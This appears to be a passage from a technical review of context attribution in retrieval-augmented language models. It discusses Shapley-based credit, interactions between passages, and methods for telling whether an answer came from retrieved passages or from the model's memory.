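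The trees work well because when a group of players interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In tests on reviews and captions, when a group was among the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member were too. A passage can have a large individual effect without being useful alone, because Butler and colleagues average effects over all coalitions. If two passages work only as a pair, each gets a large individual effect because adding it helps whenever the other is present.

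The same averaging explains how a weighted sum can rank passages well in a game that is far from additive. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which its linear method ranked the two segments needed to answer "Are both Dictyosperma and Huernia described as a genus?" as the top two of eleven. The paper also argues that correlations in the fitted model's uncertainty reveal interactions, such as a correlation of 0.18 between two segments about Huernia. These correlations are weak evidence of interactions, because in a standard linear model they depend on which segments the method tried together and only indirectly on how the answer changed.

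Shapley residuals, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021, measure how far each player's marginal contributions are from those of an additive game. A passage that adds the same amount to every coalition has a residual of zero. With two passages, each one's residual is half the size of their interaction. In the first worked example, where A scored 0.2, B scored 0.4 and both scored 0.8, the interaction was 0.2, so each residual is 0.1. A developer could report this beside the credits of 0.3 and 0.5 as a warning, though a redundancy of 0.2 would also give residuals of 0.1.

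### Why accurate Shapley values don't imply an additive game

KernelSHAP calculates Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum, so its success can look like evidence that the scores are additive. But a complete fit gives the exact Shapley values for any game. Besides matching the empty and full coalitions exactly, it gives every other coalition S the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

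where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten passages, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five.

If every coalition counts equally and the fit doesn't have to match any of them exactly, the weights are the Banzhaf values instead. ContextCite removes sources at random so that every coalition is equally likely. Without its penalty, and with enough runs, it would therefore give the Banzhaf values of the game on the logit scale.

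Suppose an answer needs all three passages in the prompt. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The two fits predict these scores:

| Passages present | True score | KernelSHAP fit | Uniform fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Over the eight coalitions, the uniform fit has an R² of 0.43 and the KernelSHAP fit −0.90. The Shapley values are exact and divide the full score correctly, but they predict the scores of the other coalitions worse than a constant would.

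Kang and colleagues saw this with real models. On the shortest HotpotQA contexts, KernelSHAP had an R² of −1.09, compared with 0.38 for the uniform fit. Sampling error may account for some of that, but even exact Shapley values would not be the best predictors under random removal. A high LDS for ContextCite therefore shows that some weighted sum can rank the coalitions well, but the Shapley values may differ from the weights in that sum.

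### Tests with ten retrieved passages

Nematov and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to ordinary retrieval, because the players are whole documents. They used three small open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical collection. Each question had ten documents. Five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant.

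With 100 of the 1,024 coalition scores, KernelSHAP's credits correlated above 0.95 with the exact Shapley values. Kendall's tau, which measures only how well the rankings agree, was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. ContextCite came close to these results. Both methods improved steadily as the sample grew from 32 to 64 to 100 scores. In an additive game, eleven well-chosen scores would be enough to determine the constant and all ten weights, so the continued improvement is a sign of interactions.

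They also tested whether the credits could identify the set of documents whose removal lowers the score most. For each k from two to five, they found this set by trying every set of k documents, then counted how many of its members were among the k documents with the most credit. The ranges below cover the three models on Natural Questions.

| Documents removed (k) | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Random choice |
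|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.50 |

In an additive game, both methods would score 1 in every row, because removing a set of documents would lower the value by exactly the sum of their credits. Scores below 1 are therefore direct evidence of interactions, but they don't measure how large the interactions are, because even a small one can change which of two nearly equal documents belongs in the set.

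Leave-one-out probably does worse than the Shapley value because it undercredits documents that repeat each other. At k = 5, leave-one-out is only slightly better than choosing at random. The gap was smaller on BioASQ, where the Shapley value scored 0.78 to 0.82 and leave-one-out scored 0.65 to 0.76.

The Shapley value isn't designed to solve this problem either. On Natural Questions, ContextCite with 100 runs found the most damaging pair for Llama with a precision of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the exact Shapley value.

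### Complementary facts and multi-hop questions

In their tests with invented people and places, Nematov and colleagues used 20 questions for each kind of relationship between documents. The complementary questions ask for two separate facts. For example, one document describes Elara Vayne as a starship navigator, another describes Jax Korden as the guardian of a gate, and the question asks for both jobs. On the complementary question they show in detail, every method picked out the same two relevant documents as the exhaustive search.

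When the answer is scored by log-probability, this game is close to additive, even though a complete answer needs both documents. The part about Vayne depends on one document, the part about Korden depends on the other, and the log-probabilities of the two parts add up. If a judge instead gave 1 to a complete answer and 0 to anything less, the same question would be a case of pure synergy.

The multi-hop questions gave a less expected result. On average over the 20 questions, the document that stated the answer got much more credit on all three models. One question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A says that the most popular actor is Lyra Vael, and document B says that Lyra Vael earns about 50 million Credits per major project. All the methods gave B more credit than A, and swapping the documents didn't change that.

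Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the linking document. They intended A and B each to be useless alone, but then the two would receive equal credit by symmetry. If the other eight documents have no effect, B's exact Shapley value exceeds A's by v(B) − v(A). B's higher credit therefore means that B alone made the saved answer more likely than A alone did.

The wording of the saved answer suggests why. It names Lyra Vael before giving the salary, so when the model predicts the salary, the supplied tokens already contain the name that document A was supposed to provide. A model with only B could also guess the name, because B mentions Lyra Vael and neither of the two irrelevant documents that the paper prints names another actor.

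Suppose the two parts of the answer have these probabilities:

| Documents in the prompt | Name | Salary, once the name is supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Measured in log-probability, document A gets 2.48 in credit for the name and none for the salary. Document B gets 2.07 for the name and 4.50 for the salary. B's total is 6.57, or 73% of the credit, although the question was meant to need both documents equally.

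Scoring the name and the salary separately would show how much of the imbalance comes from the supplied tokens. A better test would save only "50 million Credits" as the answer and add several other actors' salaries to the prompt. The model would then need A to choose the right salary, so the two documents should receive more similar credit.

*Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a set of slides about this work by Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, suggests Shapley interactions as a way forward. But with the probabilities above, the interaction between A and B is −4.04, so an interaction score would label the documents redundant, since either can supply the name and B alone can supply the salary. If the saved answer already links the documents, no rule for dividing its score can recover how important that link was.

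### Removing both supporting passages

Newer studies have looked at interactions by changing one or two passages at a time. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 five retrieved passages per question from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop collection. Removing both supporting passages hurt performance far more than removing either one alone, a result they describe as a non-additive interaction.

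That comparison alone doesn't show that the answers are non-additive. If two passages each add 0.3 in an additive game, removing both lowers the value by 0.6, twice as much as removing one. The game is non-additive if the joint loss differs from the sum of the separate losses. The result also counts against strict synergy, because if the answer needed both passages, removing one would already cause the full loss. The models could apparently still answer some questions with one passage missing, perhaps by guessing or from memory.

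Their test with duplicates is clearer evidence. A second copy of a passage often left the answer unchanged, whereas in an additive game it would add as much as the first. The second copy did somewhat affect the models' reported confidence, so a copy isn't always a null player if the score includes confidence.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports a "weakest link" pattern. When the necessary facts are in different parts of a long prompt, accuracy falls to the level of the fact in the part that the model uses least well. This resembles a score equal to the lower of two reliabilities. If the model uses one fact with a reliability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, the score is 0.5, and raising the first to 1 doesn't change it, whereas in an additive game any improvement would raise the score. The experiment moved facts around instead of deleting them, so it doesn't directly measure the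 interaction between two passages.

### Where additivity is a fair approximation

A weighted sum is usually adequate when each statement in the answer depends on one or two sources that don't repeat each other. News summaries and questions about a single article often fit this description, as the LDS figures suggest. So do answers that list separate facts, provided the score is a log-probability. A weighted sum can also be good enough for a developer who just wants a shortlist of passages to inspect, since passages that work only in combination still tend to rank near the top.

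An additive model is a poor approximation when retrieval returns several versions of the same fact, or when the LLM has to combine passages for an answer that none of them states. In such cases, it is also risky to use the credits to predict the effect of a deletion. In the SPEX results, the error was more than half of the variation for most of the HotpotQA contexts, although these results come from a 3-billion-parameter model and newer models may combine sentences differently.

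A developer can check how additive a particular answer is with little extra computation. After calculating the credits, they can score all eight combinations of the three highest-ranked passages, keeping the other passages in the prompt. If removing a passage lowers the score by about the same amount in every combination, its credit is a reasonable guide to what deleting it would do. If removing it lowers the score only when a second passage is also gone, the two are backups for each other, and the developer should keep at least one.

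## Can attribution scores tell memory from passages?

The model's memory can supply the same information as a passage, just as another passage can, but changing the prompt can't remove memory. A passage with a low score may therefore be irrelevant, or it may repeat information already in the model's memory. Trinh and colleagues tested whether four attribution methods, which score how much each passage contributed to an answer, can distinguish these cases.

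### Teaching a model the answers

To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on their collection of cybersecurity texts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With no passages in the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

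The test set has 1,987 questions with six passages each. Three come from the texts used for fine-tuning, and three from a second collection not used for fine-tuning. For each question, a search found ten candidates in each collection, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded their relevance and kept the best three. GPT-4o then rewrote the six shuffled passages as one coherent document, with markers showing where each part came from.

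Four methods scored the passages: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM. Only TokenShapley is based on the Shapley value, and its score function does not account for memory. TracLLM repeatedly splits the passages into halves and keeps the highest-scoring parts. A part's score is the larger of twice its leave-one-out score and its gain when added to an empty prompt.

Trinh and colleagues also checked on the original models whether the top-scoring passages were useful. On Qwen3 32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone gave the same accuracy gain as all six. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the remaining three still provided 56% of it. The passages in this test overlap a good deal, which affects how to interpret the main results.

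### Rankings before and after learning

The first main measure compares how a method ranks the passages on the original model and on the fine-tuned one. It uses rank-biased overlap, which looks at the top passage in both rankings, then the top two, then the top three, and so on:

overlap = (1 − ρ) · Σ ρᵈ⁻¹ · (share of the top d passages that both rankings contain), summed over d.

With ρ = 0.5, agreement on the top passage has a weight of 1/2, on the top two 1/4, and on the top three 1/8. Identical rankings score 1, but swapping just the first and second passages lowers the score to about 0.5.

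| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the lowest figures are barely better than chance. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on the model's knowledge as well as on the passages.

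Learned facts may not account for all of the change in ranking. If fine-tuning changed the answer to a question, the two rankings may be for different answers. When passages overlap, their scores can be nearly equal, so a small change can reorder them. ContextCite could rank the passages differently in two runs on the same model, because it chooses coalitions at random. Repeating the comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the change in ranking comes from learning the relevant facts.

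After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, while those from TokenShapley changed only slightly. The first three methods measure changes in the answer's log-probability, which are smaller when the model can already produce the answer. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9 before fine-tuning, and from 0.85 to 0.95 afterwards. Its contribution falls from ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.10 to ln(0.95/0.85) ≈ 0.11, even though its text hasn't changed.

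### Sorting passages by origin

The second main measure, source separation precision, tests whether the scores reveal which passages come from the fine-tuning texts. It uses only questions that the model could answer without passages after fine-tuning but not before. Each method labels every passage as "in-weight" (from the fine-tuning texts) or "in-context" (from the other collection), and the measure is the share of correct labels. Guessing would score 0.5. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, and all the others were close to 0.5.

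None of the four methods produces such labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert their scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as in-context if it has at least a sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, let r be a passage's positive score divided by the highest score. Let p, from 0 to 1, measure how well the model can recover the answer without passages. The passage counts as in-context if r is positive and at least p(1 − r). When p is 1, a passage needs at least half the highest score.

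Both rules compare the passages with one another, so they discard much of the information in the downward shift. If all six scores fall to a tenth of what they were, every r and every share of the total stays the same. The passage with the highest positive score always counts as in-context, even if the model no longer needs any of the six.

A different cutoff would not have helped much. Trinh and colleagues also measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage from one group scores higher than one from the other. The AUC was close to 0.5 on both 8B models, as expected for scores unrelated to origin.

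This result may be due more to the labels than to any flaw in the methods. The labels record where a passage came from, whereas removal scores measure whether the answer depends on it. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 0.9 from memory and is given six passages that all state the fact it has learned, three from the fine-tuning texts and three new. Removing any one of them doesn't change the model's score, so all six get zero even though their labels differ.

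Treating memory as a player would not reveal the labels either. Suppose the model would score 0 without the fact and 0.8 with one or more of the passages. Memory then gets a credit of 0.21 and each passage gets 0.11. The passages are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal credit whatever their origin. The credits would show that memory could supply the answer, but sorting the passages by credit would do no better than chance. A source separation near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence against the Shapley value with memory as a player, which none of the four methods calculates.

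Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge, and three rounds of fine-tuning may store facts differently. The test questions and their answers are also formally defined as coming from the training set. If the model was trained on these question-answer pairs, it could have learned the answers without learning much from the passages.

### Two readings of a low score

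A score near zero for the pandas documentation page is correct for a developer checking whether deleting the page would change the answer, but misleading for a reader checking whether the page supports the answer.

Trinh and colleagues want a passage that contributes to a correct response to score highly, even if the model also has the knowledge in its weights. This is closer to measuring whether the passage supports the answer than how removing it changes the answer. They worry that a system might discard a low-scoring page that a reader needs to verify the answer. A separate check of whether each passage supports the answer would avoid this problem without changing the removal scores.

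Reporting the closed-book score beside the passage scores would also help explain a low passage score. If the closed-book score is high, the model may have already known the fact. If the closed-book score is low, memory is a less likely explanation, but another passage may contain the same information.

### When a passage contradicts memory

Abbas and colleagues changed dates in the passages to see which source a model followed. They also tested how well attribution scores predict whether the model gives the changed date or the original. The AUC below is the probability that a method rates a claim from memory as more likely to come from memory than a claim from the passages.

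| What the method measures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed date when all passages are removed | 0.70–0.88 |
| The same change over the whole sentence | 0.62–0.75 |
| Largest leave-one-out score of any passage | 0.54–0.67 |
| ContextCite, on Qwen2.5 7B only | 0.51 |

The first three rows cover six models. Looking only at the date helps because most of the other words in the sentence are easy to predict from either source. Leave-one-out does poorly partly because memory and the other passages can still supply the date after one passage is removed.

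Even the best method mostly detects whether the model knew the date, not whether it used that knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the date without passages for 220 of the claims. With the altered passages in the prompt, it gave the original date for only 29 of these claims and the false one for the other 191. Within this group, the AUC fell to 0.65. A high closed-book score therefore shows that memory could have supplied an answer, but the model may still have taken its answer from a passage.

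The scores were not accurate enough to warn readers about individual claims. At best, 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so most warnings would have been wrong.

Larger models sometimes explicitly used both the passages and their own memory in one response. About a quarter of Qwen2.5 14B's responses included the false date from the passages, the date from the model's memory and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Labeling such a response as only passage-based or only memory-based would leave out part of how the model produced it.

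### Reading the source from internal states

Several researchers look for the source of an answer in the model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these states. Their dataset, AttriWiki, avoids contradictions by giving the model only one usable source at a time.

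To build it, they took Wikipedia passages and chose a name in each. They used three kinds of prompts to test whether the model could recall the name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to answer from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, and the model had to read it. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

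The probe combines the layers in a weighted average and draws a linear boundary between the two kinds of answers. Its F1 score, which is 1 when every label is correct, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. A slightly more complex probe also reached 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of the probe's success.

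The probe also worked on questions from other collections without further training. It labeled 92% to more than 99% of answers correctly on SQuAD, where the model had to read a paragraph, and 96% to more than 99% on WebQuestions, where the model had to use memory. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) had trained an earlier probe on prompts that contradict a model's memory. On such prompts, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 even though it had not been trained on them, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probe.

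The answer appears in the passage in every training example of reading and in none of the examples of recall, so the probe could learn to detect whether the answer is in the prompt. Brink and colleagues tested this by pairing facts the models knew with unrelated passages that contained the answer. The probe's score fell to 0.72, so the answer's presence alone caused some of its errors.

When memory and the passage were each enough, as in the pandas example, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe does more than detect stored facts. However, nobody can check the 87.1%, because there is no independent record of which source the model used in these cases. The figure also counts whole answers and doesn't measure how much the passage contributed to any one of them. Likewise, a probability of 0.8 for memory expresses the probe's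 confidence in that label and doesn't mean that memory supplied 80% of the answer.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, detect whether a model saw a passage in training by comparing its hidden states with and without that passage. Their task is close to the one on which the attribution scores failed. Across nine models, their method reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the likelihood of the passage's text. They emphasize that their method does not certify which source the model used for an individual answer.

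The labels behind this result are also doubtful. Yu and colleagues treated Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as seen and those from after February 2018 as unseen. The models date from 2024, so they had very probably been trained on many of the later articles too. The method may have learned to distinguish older articles from newer ones rather than seen from unseen. On another collection, MIMIR, its AUC was 0.48 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

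### Turning internal states into shares

*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) describes a method that, unlike the probes, produces numerical shares for memory and context. The researchers give a model the same question and passage with three different instructions: use only prior knowledge, use only the context, or use both. They copy internal states between these runs to find the layers where the instruction has the most effect. They then learn two perpendicular directions in the hidden states, one for memory and one for context.

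For each token, let p be the size of the hidden state's component along the memory direction and c the size along the context direction. The shares are

memory = p/(p + c), context = c/(p + c).

If p is 2.4 and c is 1.6, memory gets 0.6 and the context gets 0.4.

On RAGTruth, a collection of answers with human labels for unsupported statements, Llama 3.1 8B had an average memory share of 0.54 in responses with unsupported statements and 0.51 in the others. The difference is small, but changing the components did reduce unsupported statements. In a test with 450 examples, 243 responses originally contained them. Lowering the memory component reduced that number to 202, raising the context component reduced it to 221, and doing both reduced it to 193.

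These shares add up to 1 because the method divides each number by their sum, so they don't divide the answer's score as Shapley values do. Memory could get a positive share even for a question about an invented person, whereas a Shapley calculation would give memory zero if it never changed the score. The method also ignores the sign of each component, so a state pointing away from the memory direction counts the same as one pointing toward it. The method gives the whole context a single share and would need another step to divide it among passages.

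Islam and colleagues found that answers aligned more with memory when memory and context agreed, but Brink and colleagues' probe usually attributed answers to the context when either source was enough. The tests used different questions: many of Islam and colleagues' agreeing examples came from common-sense questions, while Brink and colleagues' came from questions about a paragraph. The disagreement still shows that these internal measures are not interchangeable.

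### Tracing an answer through the network

An earlier approach intervenes inside the network instead of training a classifier. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, applied causal mediation analysis to Atlas, a language model trained together with its search system. They selected questions that Atlas could answer correctly with or without a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with a false one, such as Milan instead of Stockholm for the capital of Sweden.

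Their outcome measure is Y = log[P(false answer)/P(true answer)], and the total effect is the change in Y when the passage changes. Atlas gave the true answer, Stockholm, a probability of 0.84 with the original passage, and the false answer, Milan, 0.95 with the altered one. If Milan had a probability of 0.01 before the change and Stockholm had 0.03 after it, Y rises from −4.43 to 3.46, a total effect of 7.89. A small total effect would mean that the model answered from memory.

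To find the indirect effect of one part of the network, they run the model on the original passage but insert that part's internal state from the altered run. The resulting change in Y is the effect that passes through that part. Atlas mostly copied from the passage, and the largest effects came from the tokens of the answer's name. In a second experiment, the words for the subject and the relation, such as "Sweden" and "capital", helped determine whether the model treated the passage as relevant.

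Some of the examples also show that a passage can cause an answer without supporting it. Atlas still answered Stockholm when the passage described Milan as the capital of Italy. But when the passage only mentioned that Milan had become well known in Sweden, Atlas answered Milan with a probability of 0.98.

An indirect effect resembles the gain from adding one player to an empty coalition. If parts of the network interact, their separate effects may not add up to the total effect, so those effects aren't shares of the credit. Farahani and Johansson also caution that ordinary language models may behave differently from Atlas, which learned to work with retrieved passages during training.

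Finding the memory itself in the weights has proved harder. Augenstein reviews a comparison of instance attribution, which is meant to find the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and neuron attribution, which is meant to find the neurons responsible. The two methods traced the same predictions to different knowledge. Fine-tuning on the examples chosen by instance attribution also worked no better than fine-tuning on as many random ones, probably because the chosen examples were less varied.

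### A balance that changes with the prompt

Even an accurate measurement for one prompt may be a poor guide to how the model will use memory in another. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. With Qwen3 14B, keeping the false statement but replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed the rate of answers from memory by 95 percentage points.

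Training after pretraining also had inconsistent effects. On average, it raised reliance on memory by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 models and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3. A longer, coherent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to follow the context. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

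This helps explain why earlier experiments reached such different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two of them. In one, researchers swapped a name in the passage, and models still answered from memory in 47% of cases. In the other, models followed fluent false evidence in 96% of cases. In a third experiment, with 50 to 100 passages, models answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. Augenstein adds that such conflicts are rare in text retrieved for real questions, and that artificial tests exaggerate their importance. Most retrieved passages are more like the pandas page, which agrees with the model's memory, so the answer doesn't show which source the model used.

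Instructions can also stop a model from using what it knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages. When it received three irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. If the closed-book score of 0.837 were the baseline for dividing credit, the irrelevant passages would share a credit of −0.837. Much of that loss may come from the instruction, which the closed-book test did not include. Measuring the passages' own effect requires the same instructions for every coalition, but "answer only from the context" makes little sense when there is no context. With such an instruction, using the closed-book score can credit memory with answers that the model would not give when passages are present.
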